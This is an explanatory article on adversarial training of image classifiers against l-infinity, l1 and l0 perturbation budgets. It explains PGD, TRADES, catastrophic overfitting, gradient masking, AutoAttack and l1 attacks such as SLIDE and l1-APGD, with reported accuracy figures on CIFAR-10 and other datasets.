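# Adversarial training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks: what each resists and what it costs in clean accuracy

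## What does a threat model allow, and what does adversarial training do with it?

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, harder to fool. Someone who knows a neural network can make a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network misclassify it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and this weakness has drawn wide attention since about 2013. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. When they changed the brightness of each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction increased the network's error, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

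Adversarial training trains a network on altered inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly too. Nobody can train against every conceivable alteration, so the designer must first decide which ones to train against. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Even a stated limit can be too generous. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label.

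A threat model states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Someone attacking an image classifier usually wants any wrong answer, whereas someone attacking a malware detector wants one particular mistake, a malicious program classified as benign. Most of this research assumes a "white-box" attacker, who can see everything about the model, including its weights. The designs differ in the capabilities they allow. They usually measure the size of the change to the input with a norm and cap it at a budget small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that such caps match real attackers poorly, but defend them as precise enough to test. They also argue that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly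 fail against more realistic ones.

### Three ways to measure a change

The input is a list of numbers x. The attacker adds a list δ of the same length, giving the altered input x + δ. Each norm reduces δ to one number in a different way.

- The **ℓ∞ norm** is the largest change to any single value: max |δᵢ|.
- The **ℓ1 norm** is the total change, the sum of all the |δᵢ|.
- The **ℓ0 norm** is the number of values that change at all, however far each one moves. (Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling δ does not double it.)

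The ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is ordinary straight-line distance and falls between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

An input with only three values is a point in three-dimensional space. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move the input anywhere within a cube around that point, and at each corner of the cube every value has changed by the full budget. An ℓ1 budget gives an octahedron, and at each corner the attacker has used the whole budget on one value. An ℓ0 budget of one changed value gives three lines that cross at the original input, and a budget of two gives three planes.

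The ℓ∞ cube and the ℓ1 octahedron are convex, meaning that the midpoint between any two allowed changes is also allowed. The ℓ0 set is not convex. With a budget of one pixel, an attack can alter pixel A or pixel B, but the average of those two changes alters both pixels and exceeds the budget. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) attribute much of the difficulty of ℓ0 attacks to this, because the standard search methods move in small steps and work best on convex sets.

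Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so the true threat model is the part of each shape that fits inside that range. This trims very little from the ℓ∞ shape, but *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that it changes the ℓ1 shape a great deal. A common ℓ1 budget is 12, and reaching a corner of the diamond would mean spending all of it on a single pixel value, which can change by at most 1.

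### The same image under three budgets

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. For ℓ0 attacks on images, researchers usually count pixels instead of values. In the convention Zhong and Liu follow, a pixel counts as changed if any of its three channels changes, so an attacker allowed 20 pixels can change up to 60 values.

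| Budget | Furthest one value can move | Most values that can move | Largest possible total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 0.031 | 3,072 | about 96 |
| ℓ1 = 12 | 1 | 3,072, by about 0.004 each | 12 |
| ℓ0 = 20 pixels | 1 | 60 | 60 |

The ℓ∞ attacker can change every value in the image by up to 8/255, which is too little for any single change to stand out. Together, these changes can add up to eight times the total allowed to the ℓ1 attacker. The ℓ1 attacker's budget of 12 units is enough to take 12 values from black to white, move 382 values (an eighth of the image) by the full 8/255, or shift every value by about one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The budget doesn't force ℓ1 attacks to be sparse, though they often are and are often described that way. The pixel-sparse attacker can change 20 pixels to any colours but can't change the other 1,004.

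None of these sets contains another. An ℓ∞ change that moves every value by the full amount allowed exceeds the ℓ1 and pixel budgets. An ℓ1 change exceeds the ℓ∞ budget if it moves one value across its range, and the pixel budget if it spreads over the whole image. Changing twenty pixels can exceed both the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets. This holds for every image because each value can move by at least 0.5 in one direction. Croce and Hein (2021) show in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ∞ set contains the other as long as the ℓ1 budget lies between the ℓ∞ budget and that budget times the number of values. For CIFAR-10, that range is 0.031 to 96.4, and the customary ℓ1 budget of 12 is well within it.

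The sets of allowed changes overlap. Twenty pixels whose values each move by 0.2 or less also fit the ℓ1 budget of 12, and a faint change to a single pixel fits all three budgets. But the budgets can't be converted into one another, because ℓ∞ limits the largest change to any value, ℓ1 limits the sum of the changes, and ℓ0 limits the number of pixels changed. If one model gets 50% of images right at ℓ∞ = 8/255 and another gets 50% right at ℓ1 = 12, the two tests were not equally hard, and the budgets alone don't show which was harder.

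The right norm also depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues suggest that ℓ0 deserves more attention than ℓ∞ when the inputs are binary, as they are in many malware detectors. (On 0/1 data every change has size 1, so ℓ1 and ℓ0 give the same number.)

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average over the training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues give the attacker a move first:

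$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, a search for the change in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to keep that worst-case loss low. The threat model enters only through S, so ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ0 training share this formula and differ in the set that the inner search has to cover.

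In practice, training alternates between the two problems. The program draws a batch of examples and searches S for a damaging change to each one, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed set after each step. The program then updates the weights as if the altered inputs were ordinary training data with their original labels. Because each update changes the weights, the program has to search again for every batch. These repeated searches make adversarial training slow, and a search that needs thousands of tries per image is impractical for training even if it works well as an attack.

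Updating the weights on the altered inputs might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst change shifts as the weights shift. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a valid direction for improving the weights. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because the loss of a typical network is not smooth and the inner search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on altered inputs fell steadily during training.

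If training drives the inner maximum close to zero, no change in S can fool the network on those examples. This guarantee depends on the search having found the real maximum, and it doesn't cover changes outside S. Ordinary training only has to separate points, but ℓ∞ training has to separate the cubes around those points, which takes a more complicated boundary and a larger network. When training against ℓ1 or ℓ0 changes, the boundary has to leave room in different directions.

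### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows, so an input counts as an error if even one allowed change makes the model misclassify it.

Union accuracy extends this to several threat models at once. The attacker may use whichever kind of change works best on each input, so the model has to withstand them all. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) consider this a more natural measure for security than the average over attack types, and the two can differ widely. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. It scored 44.3% under ℓ∞, 68.1% under ℓ2 and 48.7% under ℓ1, an average of 53.7%. Its union accuracy was 42.2%, lower than any of the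 separate scores, because the network misclassified some images under another attack that it had classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack.

Robust accuracy is much harder to compute than clean accuracy because it depends on every point in S, and there are far too many to check. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public leaderboard of robust models, notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice rules it out for large ones. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. Each adversarial example they find proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might have succeeded. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and how close it is to the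 true value depends on the best attack anyone has tried.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. At ℓ∞ = 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps.

Formal verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for some inputs, that no allowed change can cause a misclassification. For most models that bound is very loose. One exception is a handwritten-digit model trained with verification in mind. Its proven lower bound is 93.32%, and the best attack gives an upper bound of 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two.

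### Gradient masking, and how AutoAttack tries to get around it

An attack can be weak because it takes too few steps or because the model masks its gradients. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Under gradient masking, that direction no longer leads towards nearby adversarial examples, so the attack misses them and the model looks robust even though they still exist.

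Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 model whose internal scores were so large that its confidence in the correct class rounded to exactly 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero. A gradient attack on that loss left the model at 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. Stronger attacks brought it down to 40.22%. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored most of the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions.

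Masked gradients were a common problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on them. They broke six of those completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs of masking, including a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one, an attacker who does better without seeing inside the model than with full access, and a larger budget that fails to raise the attack's success. The problem persists. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing tests would have exposed significant masking in a recently proposed defence.

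The field trusts PGD-based ℓ∞ training in large part because it passed the checks that Athalye and colleagues applied. That trust does not automatically extend to other norms. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, and it learned to mask its gradients against the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. It seemed to resist them until the researchers used gradient-free attacks, which reduced its accuracy to 52%.

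AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, is now the standard test. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the inputs that survived the ones before:

1. a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the usual loss;
2. the same search with a loss that rescaling the model's scores cannot flatten;
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake;
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients.

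The variety matters because a model that withstands one of these attacks seldom withstands all four. AutoAttack also has no parameters for the user to tune, which removes a common cause of accidentally weak tests. On 49 published models, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack.

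AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In one case that Croce and colleagues describe, a model's designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack found 18.50%. Restarting its gradient-free random search 30 times lowered that to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when this search does noticeably better than the gradient-based attacks, as it did here.

The original AutoAttack covers ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Croce and Hein later added an ℓ1 version, and Zhong and Liu combined a gradient-based and a gradient-free method into Sparse-AutoAttack, a counterpart for pixel-sparse attacks. How much AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy seems to depend on the norm. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled larger sets of attacks and ran them on 13 models they had not used to choose those sets. Under ℓ1, the larger sets lowered robust accuracy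 to an average of 0.6 points below AutoAttack's figure. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The ranking of models by robust accuracy can also change with the attack budget. When they varied the budget under ℓ2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

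## How does ℓ∞ training with projected gradient descent work?

An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, so a program can keep the whole change within the budget by checking one value at a time. Mądry and colleagues built their training method on this, and most later ℓ∞ training is a variation on their method.

### The algorithm

For each training image x with label y, the program does the following:

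1. Pick a random starting change δ, with every value between −ε and ε.
2. Run x + δ through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives one number per value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
3. Move every value of δ by a fixed step α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip each value of δ to the range from −ε to ε, then clip x + δ to the valid range from 0 to 1.
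5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the final x + δ, using the original label y.

Leaving out the clip to the valid range, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y))\big)$$

The clipping is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 with seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and ε = 0.3 with 40 steps of 0.01 on handwritten digits. An attacker usually repeats the search from several random starts, but training needs only one because the program draws a new start each time it returns to an image.

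Each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimate that training with N steps takes about N times as long as ordinary training.

The weight update in step 6 uses only altered images, whereas earlier methods also used clean ones. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, compared the two approaches on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under a 2,000-step attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, the network trained only on altered images reached 39.2% accuracy, and the one trained on both kinds reached 20.9%. The cause seems to be batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over many images, because clean and altered images have different averages. When Xie and Yuille kept separate averages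 for each kind, the network trained on both reached 38.3%.

### Why the step uses only the sign

Write g for the gradient at the current point. For a small step s, the loss changes by approximately

$$\sum_i g_i s_i, \qquad \text{with } |s_i| \le \alpha \text{ for every } i.$$

Under ℓ∞, the limit on each value doesn't depend on the others, so each term gᵢsᵢ can be maximized separately. Its largest possible value is α|gᵢ|, reached by moving the full distance α in the direction of gᵢ's sign. The sign step is therefore the steepest one under ℓ∞, and it raises the loss by about α times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. Under ℓ2, a single limit applies to all the values together, so the steepest step is proportional to the gradient and moves the values with the largest |gᵢ| the most.

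The sign also discards the gradient's size, which can vary a great deal between images and during training. Mądry and colleagues give this as a practical reason for using the sign, because it makes the step size simpler to choose. The argument for using the sign holds only where the loss is roughly linear, so PGD takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

### Two steps on three pixels

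The table follows three grey pixels on the 0–255 brightness scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The gradients are invented for the example.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 120 | 3 | 200 |
| Random starting change | +7 | −2 | −3 |
| **Step 1:** gradient | +0.08 | −0.01 | −0.002 |
| Change after moving by 2 | +9 | −4 | −5 |
| After clipping to ±8 | +8 | −4 | −5 |
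| After clipping to 0–255 | +8 | −3 | −5 |
| **Step 2:** gradient | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Change after moving by 2 | +10 | −5 | −3 |
| After clipping to ±8 | +8 | −5 | −3 |
| After clipping to 0–255 | +8 | −3 | −3 |
| Final brightness | 128 | 0 | 197 |

In the first step, pixel C moves as far as pixel A, although its gradient is 40 times smaller. Before clipping, the linear estimate of the rise in loss is 2 × (0.08 + 0.01 + 0.002) = 0.184. If the step were proportional to the gradient and still moved A by 2, it would move B by 0.25 and C by 0.05, and the estimated rise would be about 0.163. The difference is small here, but many small contributions add up over a whole image.

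Pixel A reaches the edge of the box and stays there. Pixel B can't go below black, so it never uses its full budget. Pixel C reverses direction in the second step because its gradient changed sign once the other pixels had moved. An attack that took a single large step would have missed this change.

### How good is the search?

PGD can get stuck on a change that raises the loss more than nearby changes do, but not the most of any change in the box. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many points, far apart, but the loss at those points was nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

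This evidence does not prove the conjecture. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) stress in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* that PGD is not guaranteed to find a near-worst change, because a neural network's loss can have many separate peaks. Still, the conjecture has held up well for the original CIFAR-10 network. Even AutoAttack, part of which uses no gradients, lowered the network's robust accuracy to less than two percentage points below the 20-step PGD figure.

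### Budget, step size and number of steps

Training with a larger ε teaches the network to give the same answer across a larger box around each input, but it lowers clean accuracy. When Wong and colleagues doubled the ImageNet budget from 2/255 to 4/255, using a one-step version of the attack that needs less compute, clean accuracy fell from 60.9% to 55.5%. Robust accuracy fell from 43.4% to 30.2%, but they tested each network at its own training budget, so the second test was harder. A network's robust accuracy is at least as high against smaller budgets as it is at the training budget. Above the training budget, it can drop sharply, as it did shortly after 0.3 for the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues.

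The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training. Xie and Yuille found that robustness on ImageNet kept improving as they added layers, up to 638, far past the depth where extra layers stop improving ordinary accuracy much.

The steps together must be long enough to reach any face of the box from its centre. Seven steps of 2/255 cover 14/255, which is more than enough. With more steps, the attack finds more damaging changes, and training on them raises robust accuracy but usually lowers clean accuracy. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with one step from a random start and with ten steps. One-step training reached 84.3% clean accuracy and 43.3% under AutoAttack.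 Ten-step training reached 81.5% and 48.3%, and took almost three times as long.

### TRADES: putting a weight on stability

In the method of Mądry and colleagues, ε is the main control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added a separate one. They split a model's errors under attack into two parts: inputs it gets wrong even without an attack, and inputs it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

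$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x),\, f(x+\delta))\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's output. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the output from its value on the clean image, whether or not that value was correct. PGD searches for the attack that moves the output furthest. It has to start from a slightly altered image because the gradient of the second term is zero at the clean image.

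A small example shows why the two goals can conflict. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every time the number rises by ε. A classifier that learns this pattern exactly makes no errors on clean inputs, but it fails on every input under attack, because the attacker can push each one into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Raising β shifts training from favouring the first classifier to favouring the second.

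β has the same effect on real images, though they are a less extreme case. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%. Most of the gain in robustness came from the first increase, while the second added about six points and lowered clean accuracy by about five. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same change in β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

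TRADES can also beat plain PGD training on both clean and robust accuracy. In a comparison by You and Lee, it reached 82.1% clean and 50.2% robust accuracy, against 81.5% and 48.3% for PGD training, but took 50% longer to train.

The drawback, Robey and colleagues argue, is that the right β depends on the task and is hard to carry over to another. They propose setting a ceiling on the clean loss instead and looking for the most robust network that stays under it. This way they trained a CIFAR-10 network to more than 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy. Later results support their objection. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, found β = 3 best for their network, while earlier work on a different design had settled on 5. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered their clean accuracy by two points and did not improve robustness.

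### The one-step shortcut and catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is older than PGD and needs much less computation. It starts at the clean image and takes one sign step of size ε to a corner of the box. Training against it can fail completely. A CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues trained this way had 85.2% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy under a strong PGD attack.

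They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. The network first gains real robustness, then loses all of it within a couple of passes through the data. In one run at 8/255 described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against PGD suddenly dropped at about the 13th pass, while accuracy against FGSM jumped. Anyone who tested only against FGSM, the training attack, would have seen an improvement.

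Wong and colleagues suspect that the training examples are too uniform. FGSM changes nearly every value by exactly ε, which puts the examples near the corners of the box, so the network can learn to classify only those corners correctly. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes tended to lie between the centre and the faces of the box, whereas in a sound network they lay near the faces. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the same collapse to gradient masking against the one-step attack. The two explanations are compatible because an attack that takes only one step can't correct a misleading gradient. When ε is small, the loss inside the box is often nearly linear, and Mądry and colleagues observed that FGSM then finds much the same changes as PGD.

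In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a random start was enough to prevent the collapse, raising robust accuracy from zero to 44.0%. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. Training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD, which reached 50.7%. But the collapse returned with a step of 16/255, which always ends on the surface of the box. To catch a collapse with little extra compute, they suggest running a short PGD attack on one batch after each pass through the data and stopping training if accuracy suddenly drops.

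The random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, and researchers still treat the collapse as the main obstacle to fast training. *SORA* (2026) proposes a newer fast method and includes plain FGSM as a baseline for judging whether other methods overcome the collapse.

You and Lee's remedy changes the loss instead of the attack. The usual classification loss is a curve over the network's output scores, and its curvature never exceeds ½. A parabola with that curvature that touches the loss at the clean image's scores therefore never falls below it:

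$$L_{\text{QUB}} = L(f(x)) + \big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^{\top}\nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

In this formula f gives the scores. The first term is the clean loss, the second is the rise that the slope predicts, and the third penalises any movement of the scores, even movement that did no harm this time. Training on this upper bound makes the loss flatter around each image, so a crude attack leaves fewer gaps. Their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how much depends on the attack that goes with it:

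| Training attack | Clean / robust, usual loss | Clean / robust, quadratic bound | Hours, usual loss / bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 84.3% / 43.3% | 71.1% / 38.5% | 0.86 / 1.16 |
| One step, stronger noise | 81.2% / 45.2% | 80.8% / 47.0% | 0.58 / 0.70 |
| One step, starting from stored earlier attacks | 81.5% / 48.4% | 80.5% / 48.4% | 0.89 / 1.19 |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.5% / 48.3% | 80.2% / 49.9% | 2.34 / 2.64 |

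Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack. The bound raised the robust accuracy of the one-step method with stronger noise by nearly two points, but it lowered both clean and robust accuracy for the method of Wong and colleagues. You and Lee attribute this drop to the plain random start, which often produces poor attacks, so that the bound smooths the loss in the wrong places. Without the bound, the method that reuses stored attacks matched ten-step PGD in well under half the time, so a better starting point can matter more than a better loss. You and Lee also moved gradually from the bound to the usual loss during training. For ten-step PGD, this gave 82.8% clean and 49.0% robust accuracy, both higher than with the usual loss alone.

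### Where CIFAR-10 stands now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on the RobustBench leaderboard. MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network, is the most robust at ℓ∞ = 8/255, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. A transformer from Wu and colleagues is nearly as robust, with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy. The MeanSparse network's clean accuracy is about 6 points higher than that of the first PGD-trained network, and its robust accuracy is about 31 points higher.

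The attack used during training has hardly changed. Wu and colleagues used ten-step TRADES, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used it too, reaching 74% robust accuracy. Most of the gain came from training data. Wu and colleagues' network reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40-step PGD when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images. The same design reached 94.4% and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images came from an image generator.

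Model size and training time added less. The baseline accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.3%. A larger transformer added 0.9 points, three times as much training added 1.2, and the larger model with five times as much training added 3.7. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which is a lot for a dataset of tiny pictures.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) made a small addition to the leading model after training. With the weights frozen, it replaces any internal value close to its average over the training images with that average, which erases many of the small disturbances an attack causes. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The gradient is zero wherever values are replaced, which gives gradient-based attacks less information, so this 1.6-point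 gain warrants more caution than the gains from data and scale.

Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness improves with model size, data and image quality, and their fitted curves level off near 90%. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what their best model used. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the images AutoAttack had altered to fool that model. Some of those images no longer looked like their original class, so even at 8/255 the standard test marks some reasonable answers wrong.

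## Why is training against ℓ1 attacks harder, and how is it done?

Unlike an ℓ∞ attack, an ℓ1 attack has a single limit on the total change to the image, so changing one value more leaves less room to change the others. The attack therefore has to choose which values to change as well as whether to raise or lower them. Most of the difficulty of ℓ1 training comes from how attacks choose which values to change.

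### The steepest step changes one value

As before, write g for the gradient and s for a small step. The loss still rises by approximately the sum of all the gᵢsᵢ, but the limit now applies to the total:

$$\max_s \sum_i g_i s_i \qquad \text{with } \sum_i |s_i| \le \alpha.$$

Each unit of change to value i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the whole step should go to the value with the largest |gᵢ|. In the earlier example, the three pixels have gradients of 0.08, −0.01 and −0.002. A sign step that moves each pixel by 2 uses 6 units of change and raises the loss by about 0.184. The steepest ℓ1 step puts all 6 units on pixel A and raises the loss by about 0.48.

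A single step that changes only one value is efficient, but a series of them is very slow. Starting from the clean image, ten steps change at most ten of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, each by no more than 1, so they can't use up the customary ℓ1 budget of 12. Tramèr and Boneh ran PGD with these single-value steps for up to 1,000 steps on undefended networks and found that steps changing many values at once raised the loss far more.

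### SLIDE: moving the top few percent

Tramèr and Boneh call their alternative the sparse ℓ1 descent attack, or SLIDE. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient, ignoring any value that is already at 0 or 1 and that the gradient would push further out.
2. Keep the values whose gradients are in the top few percent by size.
3. Move all of these by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the moves add up to a fixed total.
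4. Project the whole change back onto the ℓ1 ball, the set of changes within the budget.

The projection shrinks every change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, with λ just large enough to bring their total size down to ε. Changes smaller than λ become zero, which is one reason ℓ1 attacks tend to be sparse.

With the usual setting of 1%, each attack step changes 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained with one fixed percentage overfitted to the attack and gained no general robustness. They therefore picked a random percentage between 0.5% and 20% for each attack, and used 20 steps because the attack was too weak with ten. At a budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, their CIFAR-10 network reached 90.8% clean accuracy and 66.2% robust accuracy under three kinds of ℓ1 attack. An ordinarily trained network had 95.7% clean accuracy and 0% robust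 accuracy. The 66.2% figure probably overstates robustness somewhat, since stronger ℓ1 attacks came later.

### ℓ1-APGD: taking the valid range into account

SLIDE projects onto the ℓ1 ball and then clips the pixels to the valid range from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein showed that this wastes some of the ℓ1 perturbation budget, because the projection assigns changes that would push pixels outside the valid range, and the clipping discards the excess without reassigning it to other pixels. The same two steps cause no such loss under ℓ∞, where both limits apply to each value separately.

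The table shows an invented case with three grey pixels and a budget of 1.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| Room to rise | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | |
| Change before projection | +0.90 | +0.60 | +0.40 | 1.90 |
| After projecting onto the ℓ1 ball (λ = 0.30) | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 1.00 |
| After clipping to 0–1 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.10 | **0.50** |
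| Exact projection instead (λ = 0.05) | +0.10 | +0.55 | +0.35 | **1.00** |

Pixel A is nearly white, so clipping removes most of its share, and half of the budget goes unused. The exact projection applies both limits together. If vᵢ is the change before projection and rᵢ is the room that value has in that direction, the new change has size

$$|\delta_i| = \max\{0,\ \min(|v_i| - \lambda,\ r_i)\},$$

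with λ chosen so that the total is ε, or set to 0 if the total is already within the budget. Finding λ takes a sort and one pass through the list, about as long as the ordinary ℓ1 projection.

The two-stage projection shrinks the perturbation more than necessary, especially when each step changes only a few values. In Croce and Hein's simulations, steps that changed fewer than 50 values ended far inside the ℓ1 ball after the two-stage projection, while the exact projection kept them on its surface. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, well below 50, and replacing its projection with the exact one made the attack slightly stronger.

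Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 also changes the steepest step. Once the most sensitive value reaches 0 or 1, the rest of the step goes to the next most sensitive value, and so on until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly over this range, each can move by 0.5 on average, so using a budget of 12 takes about 25 values. This partly justifies SLIDE's denser steps, which Tramèr and Boneh had chosen for speed. But the best number of values depends on the image and the gradient, so no fixed percentage suits every model. When Croce and Hein tried five settings of SLIDE on 12 networks, the usual 1% worked best on most, 3% on three and 0.1% on one.

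ℓ1-APGD adjusts how many values it changes at each step as it runs. It starts with 20% of the values, or 5% when used for training. At regular checkpoints, it takes the most damaging image found so far, counts how many values differ from the original, and sets the next steps to change two-thirds as many. This lets the attack explore widely at first and then refine its changes on fewer values. By the end, each step changes around 25 values, which is close to the theoretical figure even though the method doesn't enforce it.

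The step length starts at the full budget. If the number of values stops falling, the attack divides the length by 1.5, but never goes below a tenth of the budget. If the number is still falling, the attack restores the full length and restarts from the most damaging image. With 25 steps, ℓ1-APGD did more damage than earlier PGD attacks did with 100.

### What ℓ1-APGD training achieved

Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD at ε = 12. Earlier attempts to train against ℓ1 attacks alone had worked poorly. Croce and Hein cite one by Maini, Wong and Kolter, whose network kept less than 8% robust accuracy at this budget because of gradient masking. The most robust earlier networks, from Maini and colleagues and from Madaan, Shin and Hwang, were trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together.

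| Network | Clean | Robust, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 12 | Robust at ε = 12 as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, ℓ1 only | 87.1% | 70.6% | 60.3% | – |
| Madaan and colleagues, three norms | 82.0% | 60.6% | 51.9% | 55.0% |
| Maini and colleagues, average of three attacks | 84.6% | 60.3% | 46.8% | 54.0% |
| Maini and colleagues, three norms combined in each step | 82.1% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 53.0% |

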